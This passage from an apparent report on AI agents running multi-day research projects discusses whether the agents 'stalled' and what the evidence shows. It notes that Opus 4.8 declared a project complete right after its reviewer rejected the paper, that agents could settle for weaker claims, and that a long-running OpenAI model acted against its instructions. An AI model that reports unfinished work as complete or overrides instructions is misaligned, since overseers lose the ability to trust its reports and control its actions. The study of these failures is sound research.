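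To check whether the model or the harness caused the failures, the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. It failed in much the same ways, although it used a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had mostly used artificial changes. Opus 4.8 spent less than half of its money in both runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of it in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper.

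The evidence is limited to two research questions and a handful of runs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in their own way. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team has published the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check its interpretation.

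### Whether the research runs were stalls

The runs resemble a stall in one way. Both agents fixated on a goal, much as Opus 4.5 did during its four days outside Erika's gym. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again, although the second had about 110 hours left after rejecting its six approaches. They kept running experiments and revising drafts without getting closer to an acceptable paper.

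But an agent has stalled only if it could have made progress, which is harder to show here. Opus 4.5 later found the tree by the gym, which showed that progress had been possible, but neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.6 Sol has produced an acceptable answer to either question. The original authors took months and used far more computing power. The researchers doubt the agents would have found a positive result even with several more weeks, and they disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or fixation on an early idea.

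The agents could also end their runs by settling for a weaker result. A researcher whose search fails can still write a paper claiming that there is nothing to find, whereas a Pokémon player who can't find the gym's entrance can't earn the badge. The agents were required to produce a paper and had no way to decline, which encouraged this. Opus 4.8 declared one project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

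A harness can keep an agent from stopping early. The one for GPT-5.6 Sol restarted the model whenever it stopped with time and money left. Restarting gives the agent more time but doesn't make it choose a better direction. A fixated agent doesn't always stall, and more persistence can also be dangerous. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a long-running model's persistence had led it to act against its instructions.
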